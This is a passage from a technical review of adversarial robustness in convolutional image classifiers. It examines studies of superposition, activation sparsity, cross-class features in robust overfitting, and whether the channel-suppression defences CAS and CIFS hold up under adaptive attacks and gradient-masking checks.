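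Gorton and Lewis write that they know of no explanation for the lower error other than reduced superposition, but the redundant maps that Carletti and colleagues found suggest one. If many channels rise and fall together, one dictionary direction can reconstruct all of them, whether or not the network has reduced its superposition. There is also some doubt about which network Gorton and Lewis used. They list stage widths of 256 to 2,048 channels, which are those of ResNet-50, while a standard ResNet-18 has 64 to 512.

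Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion with a different count. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activity over a dataset and converted the shares into an *effective number of features*:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one feature has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons or channels.

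In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the effective number of features in the early layers but greatly increased it in stages 3 and 4. The increase was smaller in narrower versions of the network. In small networks on MNIST and the similar but harder Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of features when the task had two classes, and reduced it by up to 60% when the task had ten.

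Bereska and colleagues explain this by differences in spare capacity. A network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a small network or one with a difficult task loses some features. They list training strengths from 0.1 to 0.3. If these also apply to CIFAR-10 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about three times the usual 8/255, so the result may not carry over to the networks in the channel plots.

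### Why the counts differ

| Study | What it measures | Network and data | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Neurons active on any test image | Small network, MNIST | About 400 fewer |
| Carletti and colleagues | Maps dense on every image | ResNets and VGG16, CIFAR and ImageNet | More |
| Carletti and colleagues | Maps nearly identical to another | ResNets and VGG16, CIFAR and ImageNet | More |
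| Gorton and Lewis | Reconstruction error for a fixed number of features | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Lower |
| Bereska and colleagues | Effective number of autoencoder features | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Lower in early layers, higher in late ones |

Most of these results could be true of the same network. For example, a layer might have 100 channels that each fire on a different 20% of images, so that an average image activates 20 channels. Adversarial training might then silence 40 channels and make the other 60 fire on every image, in 30 pairs of duplicates. The number of channels in use would fall from 100 to 60, but the number active on an average image would rise from 20 to 60. Counting each pair of duplicates as one pattern, the number of different patterns would fall from 100 to 30 over the whole dataset but rise from 20 to 30 on an average image.

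This example also shows a gap in the argument that redundancy reduces the effective number of channels. Carletti and colleagues report the number of redundant maps and the average similarity, but not the number of clusters. If more maps are active in total, both the number of redundant maps and the number of clusters can rise.

Autoencoder feature counts can differ from channel counts in either direction. A single channel can take part in many features, so silencing 40 channels need not remove 40 features. Counts per image can also differ from counts over a dataset. If each image activates one of 100 equally common features, the average count per image is 1, but $F$ is 100. The better reconstruction in the robust ImageNet networks and the larger $F$ in the late layers on CIFAR-10 can therefore both be accurate measurements, but they lead to opposite conclusions about superposition.

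The clearest disagreement is over whether a robust network's activity is sparse, as the MNIST results suggest, or dense, as the ResNet results suggest. These networks differ in dataset, layer type and attack bound, so we cannot tell which difference explains the disagreement. Making all of these measurements on one pair of ResNet-18 networks, with both natural and attacked images, would settle much of the question.

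### Why might robustness make activity sparse?

The simplest argument starts from the gradient of a class score, which is a weighted sum over the penultimate neurons or channels:

$$\nabla_x s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\nabla_x a_k(x)$$

A ReLU neuron well below its threshold has an activation and a gradient of zero, so small pixel changes cannot affect the score through it. Silencing a neuron therefore removes one term from the sum, but a network can also make the sum small by reducing many terms slightly or by making them cancel out. Sparse activity could help, but this doesn't explain why training would produce it rather than these alternatives.

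Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, try to rule out such alternatives. They want to explain why many neurons are inactive even after standard training, and argue as follows:

1. Training tends to find *flat minima*, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.
2. Changing a layer's weights slightly can have the same effect as changing its input, so a flat minimum also makes the network robust to small changes in its hidden features.
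3. The network could achieve this with small weight matrices, with gradients that point in directions the matrices shrink, or with zero gradients for many neurons.
4. Weights tend to grow during training, which counts against small matrices. In the Transformers they measured, the relevant matrices did not shrink some directions drastically more than others. Sparse gradients are the remaining option.
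5. In a ReLU network, a neuron with a zero gradient also has a zero activation.

This theory covers fully connected blocks and Transformers, not adversarially trained convolutional networks. It also concerns changes to hidden features, whereas adversarial training changes pixels. Kumari and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were less robust at their inner layers than at the input, so robustness to pixel changes does not guarantee the robustness to hidden-feature changes that the theory requires.

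Peng and colleagues also discuss a 2023 finding by Bricken and colleagues that noise in the training samples makes activations sparser. This could help explain the silent neurons in the label-smoothed and logit-squeezed MNIST networks, both of which were trained on noisy images.

Other researchers have studied whether sparsity produces robustness. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) links robustness to sparse weights and sparse activations in the middle layers, and encourages both kinds of sparsity by removing connections and penalising large weights. Carletti and colleagues note that studies of sparsity and robustness have often reached opposite conclusions, and that most examined weights instead of activations.

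Adversarially trained networks also tend to have sparse *input gradients*, which means that only a few pixels have much effect on the score. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a theory of this pattern. If an attack can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the most it can change a linear score $f$ is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\delta\cdot\nabla f = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla f\|_1$$

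Adversarial training acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients, and such penalties tend to push small values to exactly zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks and a training objective closely related to adversarial training, in the limit of many images, many neurons and a shrinking attack bound. For attacks with a limited Euclidean length, the penalty becomes the Euclidean norm of the gradient, which does not have this tendency.

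Sparse input gradients do not imply sparse activations, or vice versa. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, each of which takes input from a different pixel of a 1,000-pixel image. Both neurons can be active on every image, even though the other 998 pixels have no effect on the score. If a network instead has 100 hidden neurons and the only active one takes input from every pixel, the activations are sparse but the input gradient is not.

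## How classes share last-layer features as adversarial training proceeds

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured how much classes share features at different points in training, which a count of active channels does not show. They distinguish *cross-class features*, such as wheels for automobiles and trucks, from *class-specific features*, which support only one class. In their networks, classes shared features much more at the most robust checkpoint than at the end of training. Wei et al. propose this loss of shared features as an explanation of robust overfitting.

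### Attribution vectors and class similarity

A class score is a sum with one term per channel, the activation times the final-layer weight. Wei and colleagues keep these terms separate in an *attribution vector*. For an image $x$ of class $i$ and a layer with $n$ channels, it is

$$A_i(x) = \big(a_1(x)\,w_{i,1},\;\dots,\;a_n(x)\,w_{i,n}\big)$$

They attack every test image of a class, average the attribution vectors, and compare the averages of each pair of classes by cosine similarity:

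$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}$$

These values form the *feature attribution correlation matrix*. To summarise it in one number, they add up all the positive values outside the diagonal:

$$\sum_{i\ne j}\max(C_{ij},0)$$

They call this sum the *class attribution similarity*, which is unrelated to the channel-suppressing module with the same abbreviation. The highest possible sum for CIFAR-10 is 90, because ten classes give 90 off-diagonal values, with each pair counted twice.

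In the following invented example, one of three channels responds to wheels, which automobiles and trucks share:

| Channel | Automobile activation | Automobile weight | Automobile attribution | Truck activation | Truck weight | Truck attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Car roof | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Cargo bed | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |

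The attribution vectors are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0.5. If further training halves both wheel weights, the vectors become (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), and the similarity falls to 0.2.

### Similarity peaks at the most robust checkpoint

The main experiment trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with PGD-10. Robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108, soon after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. The class attribution similarity was 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the last, so the average value in the matrix, with negative values counted as zero, fell from about 0.28 to 0.10. The next table adds two networks that Wei and colleagues trained with larger perturbation bounds. The first three numeric columns show the similarity, and the last three show the robust accuracy.

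| Training bound | Similarity, epoch 10 | Similarity, best | Similarity, last | Accuracy, epoch 10 | Accuracy, best | Accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

From the best checkpoint to the last, the similarity fell by 16.6, 10.2 and 9.1, and robust accuracy fell by 5.3, 4.6 and 3.2 percentage points. Networks trained with smaller perturbation bounds followed the same pattern. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the matrices of the two checkpoints did not differ significantly, and the difference grew as the bound rose to 8/255.

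The matrices also changed markedly between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The same happened on CIFAR-10 when training used a Euclidean bound of 128/255, and in DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, which relates image patches to one another instead of relying on convolutional filters. The decline therefore occurs with more than one dataset, attack and architecture.

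But similarity alone does not determine robustness. At all three bounds in the table, the last checkpoint had lower similarity than the epoch 10 checkpoint but was four to six percentage points more robust. A network has learned little by epoch 10, so this does not refute the proposed explanation, but it does mean that the similarity score cannot replace measuring robust accuracy.

Wei and colleagues also report that similarity is much lower in standard networks than in adversarially trained ones, where they say it is typically above 20. But in their table, only the best checkpoint at 8/255 exceeds 20. They calculated the standard networks' vectors from natural images and the adversarially trained networks' vectors from attacked images, so part of the difference could come from the images.

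Class averages also hide a lot of variation between images. When Wei and colleagues averaged the similarity over all pairs of images from two classes, it stayed near zero throughout training. An automobile and a truck picked at random may have very little in common, even if the averages of their classes are fairly similar. The researchers therefore matched each image with the most similar image of the other class, and this similarity again fell from the best checkpoint to the last.

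### Why would training discard useful features?

Suppose the wheel channel in the example has a weight of −1 for ship. Each unit of activation then adds 1.5 to automobile's lead over ship but nothing to its lead over truck, because automobile and truck have the same weight. Wei and colleagues argue that a network learns both shared and class-specific features early on, when the loss is high and either kind reduces it. Later, the target for an automobile image is still a probability of 1 for automobile and 0 for truck. Wheels raise both scores, so the network can reduce the training loss further by relying on features that only automobiles have. This leaves less evidence against ship when an attack disturbs those features.

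Heat maps of the image regions that support the true class illustrate this. In one example, the best checkpoint uses the whole automobile, including a wheel, while the last uses only the rounded roof. All the examples are images that the best checkpoint classified correctly and the last did not. Images with the opposite outcome would show whether the last checkpoint uses a narrower region only when it fails.

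Wei and colleagues also analyse a mathematical model with three classes and six features. Each class $i$ has one exclusive feature $x_{E,i}$, and each pair of classes shares one feature, so that $x_{C,j}$ belongs to the two classes other than $j$. A feature that belongs to an image's class has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any other feature is zero. The classifier gives all exclusive features one weight, $w_1$, and all shared features another, $w_2$:

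$$s_i = w_1\,x_{E,i} + w_2\sum_{j\ne i}x_{C,j}$$

An attack can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon<\mu/2$. Training maximises the true class's average lead over its strongest rival under attack, minus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. The best weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{\mu-2\varepsilon}{\lambda},\qquad w_2 = \max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\mu-2\varepsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

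Shared features always get the smaller weight, and once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\varepsilon_0=\frac12(\mu-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi})$ they get none.

The extra term comes from random variation. Each class shares one feature with each of its two rivals. A feature shared with one rival cancels out against that rival and helps only against the other. The strongest rival is the one with the stronger shared feature, so only the weaker shared feature helps against it. On average, the weaker feature is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ below $\mu$. If $\sigma$ were zero, the two weights would be equal and training would not favor exclusive features.

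A second theorem states that raising $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ always improves the chance that the true class beats a given rival under attack, because two independent clues are more reliable than one. For example, with $\mu=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, the threshold $\varepsilon_0$ is about 0.36, so training sets $w_2$ to zero. The true class then beats a given rival 65.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% if the weights were equal.

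In the model, a loss based on the average lead can undervalue shared features, but the model does not reproduce robust overfitting. Its loss is averaged over the whole distribution that both training and test images come from, not over a limited training set, so there is no gap between training and test performance. It also has no epochs and does not explain why a network would first learn shared features and then lose them.

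### Soft labels and hard training images

*Knowledge distillation* trains a student network partly on the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each class. A teacher might give an automobile image a 10% probability of being a truck, and training then penalizes the student less for using wheel features. In Wei and colleagues' distillation experiment, class attribution similarity did not differ much between the best and last checkpoints. They cite earlier work in which softened labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 41% to 48%.

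Their mathematical model gives the same result when they add label smoothing. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, the threshold in the example rises from 0.36 to 0.41, so training at $\varepsilon=0.4$ keeps a small weight on shared features. The true class then scores higher than a given other class 67.2% of the time. However, this result follows largely from how they wrote the loss, because the smoothed loss in the model directly rewards higher scores for the other classes, and shared features raise those scores.

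Soft labels do not always prevent robust overfitting. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained students on CIFAR-10 with five distillation methods and two robust teachers. Between the best and last checkpoints, the students lost an average of 7.23 percentage points of robust accuracy with one teacher and 0.53 with the other.

Lee and Chung trace the difference to "unlearnable" training images, which a network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained ResNet-18 in six ways, ten times each, and found 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images that every network got wrong at its most robust checkpoint. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, the number was 1,559. The teacher that led to heavy overfitting was very confident about unlearnable images, while the better teacher was uncertain about them.

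They then took a training set of images that all the ResNet-18s had learned and replaced up to 20% with unlearnable ones. Replacing more images made robust overfitting worse under ordinary adversarial training and under distillation from a confident teacher. Distillation from an uncertain teacher kept test robustness stable even at 20%. Because this experiment changed the training data directly, it is stronger evidence of a cause than a matrix that changes at the same time as robust accuracy.

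In Lee and Chung's theory, the network always learns the useful robust feature. But hard labels or a confident teacher also make it memorise noise in the unlearnable images, and an attack can use that noise to overpower the useful feature. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* also attributes the gap between training and test robustness to memorisation. It shows that a simple network can memorise, whereas a fully robust classifier needs a much more complex representation.

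The class attribution similarity can fall either because classes lose shared features or because other contributions grow. If the two vectors in the example each gain a contribution of 2 in a separate new channel, they become (1, 1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 2). Their similarity falls from 0.5 to 0.17, although the wheels contribute as much as before. Tracking the size of the shared contributions, $a_k w_{i,k}$, between the two checkpoints would help tell these two causes apart.

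The two explanations could describe the same process. To fit a cat that looks like a dog, a network may have to rely less on features that cats and dogs share. If so, removing the unlearnable images should also prevent the fall in similarity. Lee and Chung have already identified those images, so this prediction could be tested.

Researchers would have better evidence of cause if they changed the sharing itself. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) came close to doing this in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*. They found that adversarial training brings the average features of related classes closer together than standard training does, so that CIFAR-10's six animal classes form one group and its four vehicle classes another. They then added a penalty that pulls each class's score toward its group's average score, and reported better robustness. But the penalty acts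 on class scores, not channels. It also discourages a large lead over related classes, much as soft labels do, so the improvement may not come from shared features.

### Do natural and attacked class averages coincide?

Neural collapse is a pattern in penultimate activations that can emerge late in training. In full collapse, all training images of a class have the same activations, and the class averages, once the overall average is subtracted, have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* measured, among other quantities, the variation in those lengths, which shrank as standard training went on.

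Su and colleagues found that, under adversarial training, the class averages of natural and attacked training images end up pointing in almost the same direction. The attacked images remained more spread out around their averages than the natural ones. Su and colleagues used almost the same settings as Wei and colleagues did in their main experiment, including the cuts in the learning rate, but trained for twice as long.

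The angle between the natural and attacked averages grew at first and then fell, which Su and colleagues explain by the network's early inaccuracy. Early in training, the classes barely form separate clusters, so an attack cannot move an image far from its class. Clusters then form on natural images and attacks start to move images between them, until the network learns to keep the attacked images in place too.

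The angle was measured both with and without subtracting the overall average. Without the subtraction, a class average is the list of that class's average activation magnitudes. An angle near zero then means that the natural and adversarial magnitude profiles have nearly the same shape on training images, although one could be larger by a constant factor.

Matching averages on training images don't guarantee robustness on new images. In these experiments, the averages began to match as the loss on attacked training images approached zero. By then, a network on this schedule is normally well past its most robust checkpoint.

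Collapse might seem to explain the falling class attribution similarity as well, since it pushes classes apart. It does make all pairs of classes equally distant, which would remove any special closeness between automobiles and trucks. But it does not settle how many channels the classes share. Suppose a network has four classes, each channel has an activation of either 0 or 1, and the weights match the centred class averages. Two very different arrangements both satisfy the conditions for full collapse:

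| Arrangement | Channels | Cosine between centred class averages | Cosine between attribution vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each channel fires on one class | 4 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Each channel fires on a different pair of classes | 6 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

The class attribution similarity is 0 in the first arrangement and 4 in the second, so a fall in similarity gives information about the channels that the angles between class averages do not.

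Researchers also disagree about whether sharing is desirable. *CCAR* (2026) proposes a training method that confines features to separate blocks of dimensions, and calls this structure crucial for robustness because the regions of near-zero activity between the blocks can absorb an attack. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since several related classes could still use the same block.

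### Shared channels in a sorted profile

A channel that supports several classes can look less important in a profile for one class than it is. Suppose a network has ten classes, and a channel has an activation of 1 on $m$ of them and 0 on the rest. If the channel's weights are proportional to its class averages minus its overall average, as in neural collapse, its weight for each of the $m$ classes is proportional to $1-m/10$. The channel separates each of these classes from each of the other $10-m$, for a total of $m(10-m)$ pairs.

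| Classes that activate the channel | Relative weight for each of them | Pairs of classes it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25 |

A plot sorted by weight would place the channel shared by five classes after every exclusive channel of the same strength, although the shared channel separates almost three times as many pairs of classes. The most active cat channels in Yan and colleagues' plots rank only moderately by weight, and some of them may be shared channels of this kind.

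In a plot of channels sorted by activation frequency, a channel that responds to fur would be on the left for cats and on the far right for airplanes. It is still useful for this channel to stay inactive on airplanes, because an attack that activates it raises the scores of several animal classes at once. Profiles would be easier to interpret if researchers marked each channel with how many classes' natural images regularly activate it.

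## Suppressing channels as a test of what the profiles mean

If extra channel activity causes the errors that remain after adversarial training, suppressing it should help the network classify more attacked images correctly. The two groups that produced the sorted profiles tested this prediction by adding a module that scales channel activations up or down. Bai and colleagues designed channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) to suppress channels that natural images rarely activate, and Yan and colleagues designed channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS) to suppress channels with negative weights. Both groups reported higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but most of the gain disappeared under stronger attacks or fairer comparisons.

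CAS and CIFS multiply each channel by a number chosen separately for each image, based on a preliminary guess at its class. They do this because fixed multipliers would add little at the penultimate layer. With a fixed multiplier $m_k$, channel $k$ contributes $w_{c,k}\,m_k\,a_k$ to the score of class $c$, and the final layer could do the same by learning the weight $w_{c,k}\,m_k$. Basing the multipliers on a guess gives an attacker a new target, because changing the guess also changes the multipliers.

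### How CAS works

A CAS module sits after one of the network's blocks and works in four steps:

1. It pools each feature map into its channel activation, $a_k$.
2. An auxiliary classifier, which is a single linear layer with weights $M_{c,k}$, turns these activations into a preliminary score $\sum_k M_{c,k}\,a_k$ for each class.
3. The module multiplies each channel's whole feature map by one of these weights. During training it uses the weights of the true class $y$. At test time the true class is unknown, so it uses those of the class $\hat y$ with the highest preliminary score.
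4. The rest of the network processes the reweighted maps and gives the final answer.

The network and its $S$ modules train together on a joint loss:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p^{\,s}(x'),y\big)$$

Here $p$ is the final list of class probabilities, $\hat p^{\,s}$ is the list from module $s$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the modules' part of the loss. PGD creates the training images $x'$ by increasing this same joint loss.

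In the following invented example, the module has three channels and two classes, cat and dog:

| Channel | Activation | Cat weight | Dog weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The preliminary scores are 1.7 for cat and 0.8 for dog, so the module applies the cat weights. Channel 2, which mostly counts toward the dog score, shrinks to a fifth of its size. Because the formula allows negative weights, channel 3 changes sign instead of shrinking to zero, so "suppressing" only loosely describes what the module does.

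Bai and colleagues tested CAS mainly on ResNet-18, with one module after the last block. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at the last checkpoint, in per cent:

| Network | Natural images | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.27 | 46.50 | 48.97 |
| Auxiliary classifier without reweighting | 83.42 | 44.20 | 46.27 |
| CAS | 86.79 | 48.88 | 53.33 |

Under AutoAttack, CAS raised accuracy from 41.90% to 44.74% at the last checkpoint and from 46.58% to 47.40% at the best one. The middle row of the table shows a network that trains the auxiliary classifier but never multiplies the channels by the classifier's weights. This network did worse than plain adversarial training, so Bai and colleagues conclude that the suppression itself produces the gain.

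The module's position also affected accuracy under PGD-20, which was 47.84% with the module after the third block and 40.26% with it after the second. Bai and colleagues suggest that a classifier attached to an early layer does not identify the important channels well.

With CAS, all channels in the frequency profiles fired less often, especially those that natural images rarely activate. The curves for natural and attacked images also moved close together, and the same happened with TRADES, with MART and on SVHN. Bai and colleagues argue that, within one network, closer curves mean better robustness.

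### How CIFS works

Yan and colleagues objected that nobody had shown that the channels CAS suppresses are the over-active ones. CIFS selects channels explicitly by relevance, in three steps.

First, a small *probe network* predicts the class from a block's features. The later layers of the main network could do this too, but training would then involve derivatives of derivatives, which can make it unstable.

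The module next takes the probe's two highest class scores and calculates how fast their sum rises when activation increases slightly across all of channel $k$. This rate is the channel's relevance, $g_k$. During training, the module uses the true class in place of the probe's highest-scoring class.

Finally, one of three functions converts the relevances into multipliers, which together form a *mask*:

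$$\text{sigmoid: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-10 g_k}} \qquad \text{softplus: } \tfrac15\ln\!\big(1+e^{5g_k}\big) \qquad \text{softmax: } \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

For a layer with four channels, the masks would be:

| Relevance | Sigmoid | Softplus | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The sigmoid works almost like a switch that turns off negatively relevant channels and leaves most others alone. Softplus and softmax also scale the positively relevant channels by how relevant they are. Yan and colleagues used the sigmoid to test whether suppressing negative channels helps, and the other two to test whether aligning activity with relevance also helps.

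The masks are based on the top two classes because the true class is often second when an attack succeeds. Under PGD-20, robust accuracy was 47.24% with masks based on the top class alone, 51.23% with the top two, and 49.91% with the top three. With the top class alone, every attack that fooled the probe also fooled the network.

Using two classes has a drawback, however. The probe for the last block is linear, so a channel's relevance there is the sum of its probe weights for the two classes, and the mask does not reflect the difference between them. A channel with weights of 0.9 for cat and −0.9 for dog has a relevance of zero, so the sigmoid halves its activation. A channel with 0.5 for both has a relevance of one and passes through unchanged, although it does nothing to tell cats from dogs.

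### What CIFS did to the profiles

Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each mask and plotted the channels for airplanes, again sorted by final-layer weight:

| Mask | PGD-20 accuracy | Airplane profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.64% | Negative channels have magnitudes above 0.1 and fire on over 40% of images |
| Sigmoid | 49.87% | Most negative channels are below 0.05 and fire less often |
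| Softplus | 50.38% | A few channels dominate, and irrelevant ones stay below 5% of the strongest |
| Softmax | 51.23% | Most channels are usually inactive |

The softmax version also raised robust accuracy from 16.7% to 22.3% for cats and from 25.5% to 28.8% for deer. Yan and colleagues conclude that suppressing negative channels makes a network more robust, and that aligning channels' activity with their relevance improves robustness further.

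The evidence for alignment is weaker than the evidence for suppression. Accuracy differs by only 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points between the three masks, and an accuracy near 50% on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. The training also changed which channels were negative. The negative channels begin at about rank 300 in the plain network but at about rank 100 with the sigmoid, so the profiles do not follow the same channels before and after suppression.

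Another experiment tests the penultimate layer more directly. The main CIFS network has masks after both of its last two blocks, but the profiles show only the last block. Yan and colleagues also trained versions with a single mask and tested them with PGD-100. Accuracy was 44.72% without a mask, 44.81% with one after the seventh block, 45.95% with one after the eighth, and 48.74% with both. Suppressing channels only after the eighth block, where the profiles show over-activity, therefore gained 1.2 points, less than a third of the gain from both masks.

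### Attacking the module instead of the output

A network with a CAS or CIFS module produces at least two predictions, one from the module and one from the final layer. Only the final one counts as the answer, but an attack may work better if it targets the module. Yan and colleagues therefore attacked both kinds of network with a loss that mixes the two predictions, and varied the weight $\beta$ on the modules from zero to infinity. Their CAS network has two modules, which they also attacked separately. The table gives the accuracy of the final answer under PGD-100, in per cent:

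| Target of the attack | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.24 | 49.94 |
| Joint loss, $\beta=1$ | 56.02 | 48.74 |
| Joint loss, $\beta=2$ | 50.62 | 48.79 |
| Joint loss, $\beta=10$ | 47.70 | 48.70 |
| Both modules only | 46.55 | 48.82 |
| Module 1 only | 43.22 | 52.82 |
| Module 2 only | 87.72 | 50.03 |

The plain network scored 44.72%. Judged by the most harmful attack, CAS made the network slightly less robust, while CIFS still gained four points.

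The 88.24% accuracy under PGD-100 cannot be a sign of robustness, because the same network classified only 86.73% of natural images correctly. The attack corrected about 150 more classifications than it made wrong, so it was less effective than leaving the images unchanged. The gradient of the final output must have led the attack in the wrong direction.

The three-channel example illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the final layer has the same weights as the module, and we vary only channel 3, which counts against cat:

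| Channel 3 | Module: cat | Module: dog | Final: cat | Final: dog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.04 | −0.44 | Cat |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.29 | −0.74 | Cat |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | −1.04 | 1.54 | Dog |

The image is a cat, and channel 3 starts at 1. Lowering the channel to 0 reduces cat's lead in the final scores from 3.03 to 2.48, so an attack on the final output will lower the channel. But this more than doubles cat's lead in the module and makes the answer harder to change. The attack should raise the channel instead. That increases cat's lead in the final scores at first, until the module's prediction switches to dog and the dog weights replace the cat weights.

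In general, with the multipliers held fixed, the effect of channel $k$ on the true class's lead over class $c$ is

$$(w_{y,k}-w_{c,k})\,M_{y,k}$$

If the final layer and the module broadly agree about which class a channel favours, this has the wrong sign wherever $M_{y,k}$ is negative. The gradient also does not reflect that the multipliers could change, because the module's choice of class changes abruptly. This would explain the result, but Yan and colleagues do not report the signs of the module's weights, so we do not know how much of the effect it explains.

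CAS training could make the problem worse. The multipliers always come from the true class during training, so the final layer can learn to infer the label from them. At test time it would then mostly repeat the module's prediction. This fits Bai and colleagues' observation that a module near the end of the network makes predictions very similar to the final layer's.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already described this kind of mistake in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They broke thirteen published defences, almost all of which had withstood adaptive attacks by their own designers. Their advice includes finding the component a defence depends on, targeting it directly, and avoiding loss functions that can rise without making the attack stronger. The joint loss for CAS has this flaw, because an attack can raise the final-output term while making the module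 more certain of the right class.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone. The networks had trained against attacks that often failed to find adversarial examples, and they did not resist stronger attacks. CAS fits this description because it trains on images that raise the joint loss. With $\beta=2$, an attack on that loss left 50.62% of test images correctly classified, compared with 43.22% for an attack on one module. The final layer also never trains with the wrong class's multipliers, though it receives them whenever an attack fools the module.

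### Does CAS mask its gradients?

A defence causes *gradient masking* if its gradients do not help an attacker find adversarial examples. The examples still exist, but gradient-based attacks such as PGD miss them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven depended on the effect. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs:

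- a one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps;
- attacks that only query the network work better than attacks that use its gradients;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss;
- a larger bound does not make attacks more successful.

Bai and colleagues anticipated this objection and offered evidence against it. They attacked the joint loss instead of the final output alone. Accuracy fell steadily as they increased the perturbation bound, from 79.15% at 2/255 to 48.88% at 8/255 and 2.48% at 32/255. NAttack, which needs no gradients, was much less effective than PGD and left 83.32% of images correctly classified. They also attacked the module by itself with PGD-20 and measured 47.99% accuracy, compared with 46.50% for the plain network. They argued that the gain under AutoAttack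 proves the improvement is "real".

The CAS paper also compares its method with two defences already known to fail. Under attacks designed for them, k-Winners-Take-All fell from 50.72% to 16.72% and Stochastic Activation Pruning from 46.35% to 19.98%. CAS scored 53.20% and 56.47% under the same two attacks. Both scores are higher than its 48.88% under ordinary PGD-20, even though one of the attacks used 100 steps. The attacks were evidently poorly suited to CAS, so its scores under them are weak evidence of robustness.

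The NAttack result is not reassuring either. For the plain network, NAttack left 45.05% of images correctly classified, slightly fewer than PGD-20. Against CAS, it was far less effective than PGD-20, which suggests that the final scores are a poor guide for attacks that query them as well as for attacks that follow their gradients.

Other results in the same paper do match a warning sign, a one-step attack being stronger than an iterative one. At the best checkpoint, CAS raised the accuracy of the TRADES network under C&W from 50.46% to 67.77%. With CAS, the network's accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack was lower, at 63.94%. Under AutoAttack, CAS raised accuracy only from 48.28% to 48.40%. Bai and colleagues attribute the C&W results to larger margins between the classes, but if those margins protected the network, the gain should not have almost disappeared under AutoAttack. In the tests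 by Yan and colleagues, FGSM on the final output left 83.17% of images correct and PGD-100 left 88.24%, so the one-step attack was again stronger.

Bai and colleagues also tried the Margin Decomposition attack, which is designed for networks with unbalanced gradients. Against their networks trained with CAS, either alone or combined with TRADES or MART, the attack worked better on the module alone than on the joint loss, by 2.0 to 5.9 percentage points, but their main results use the joint loss. CAS still had higher accuracy than the plain network in this test, at 46.27% compared with 43.35%.

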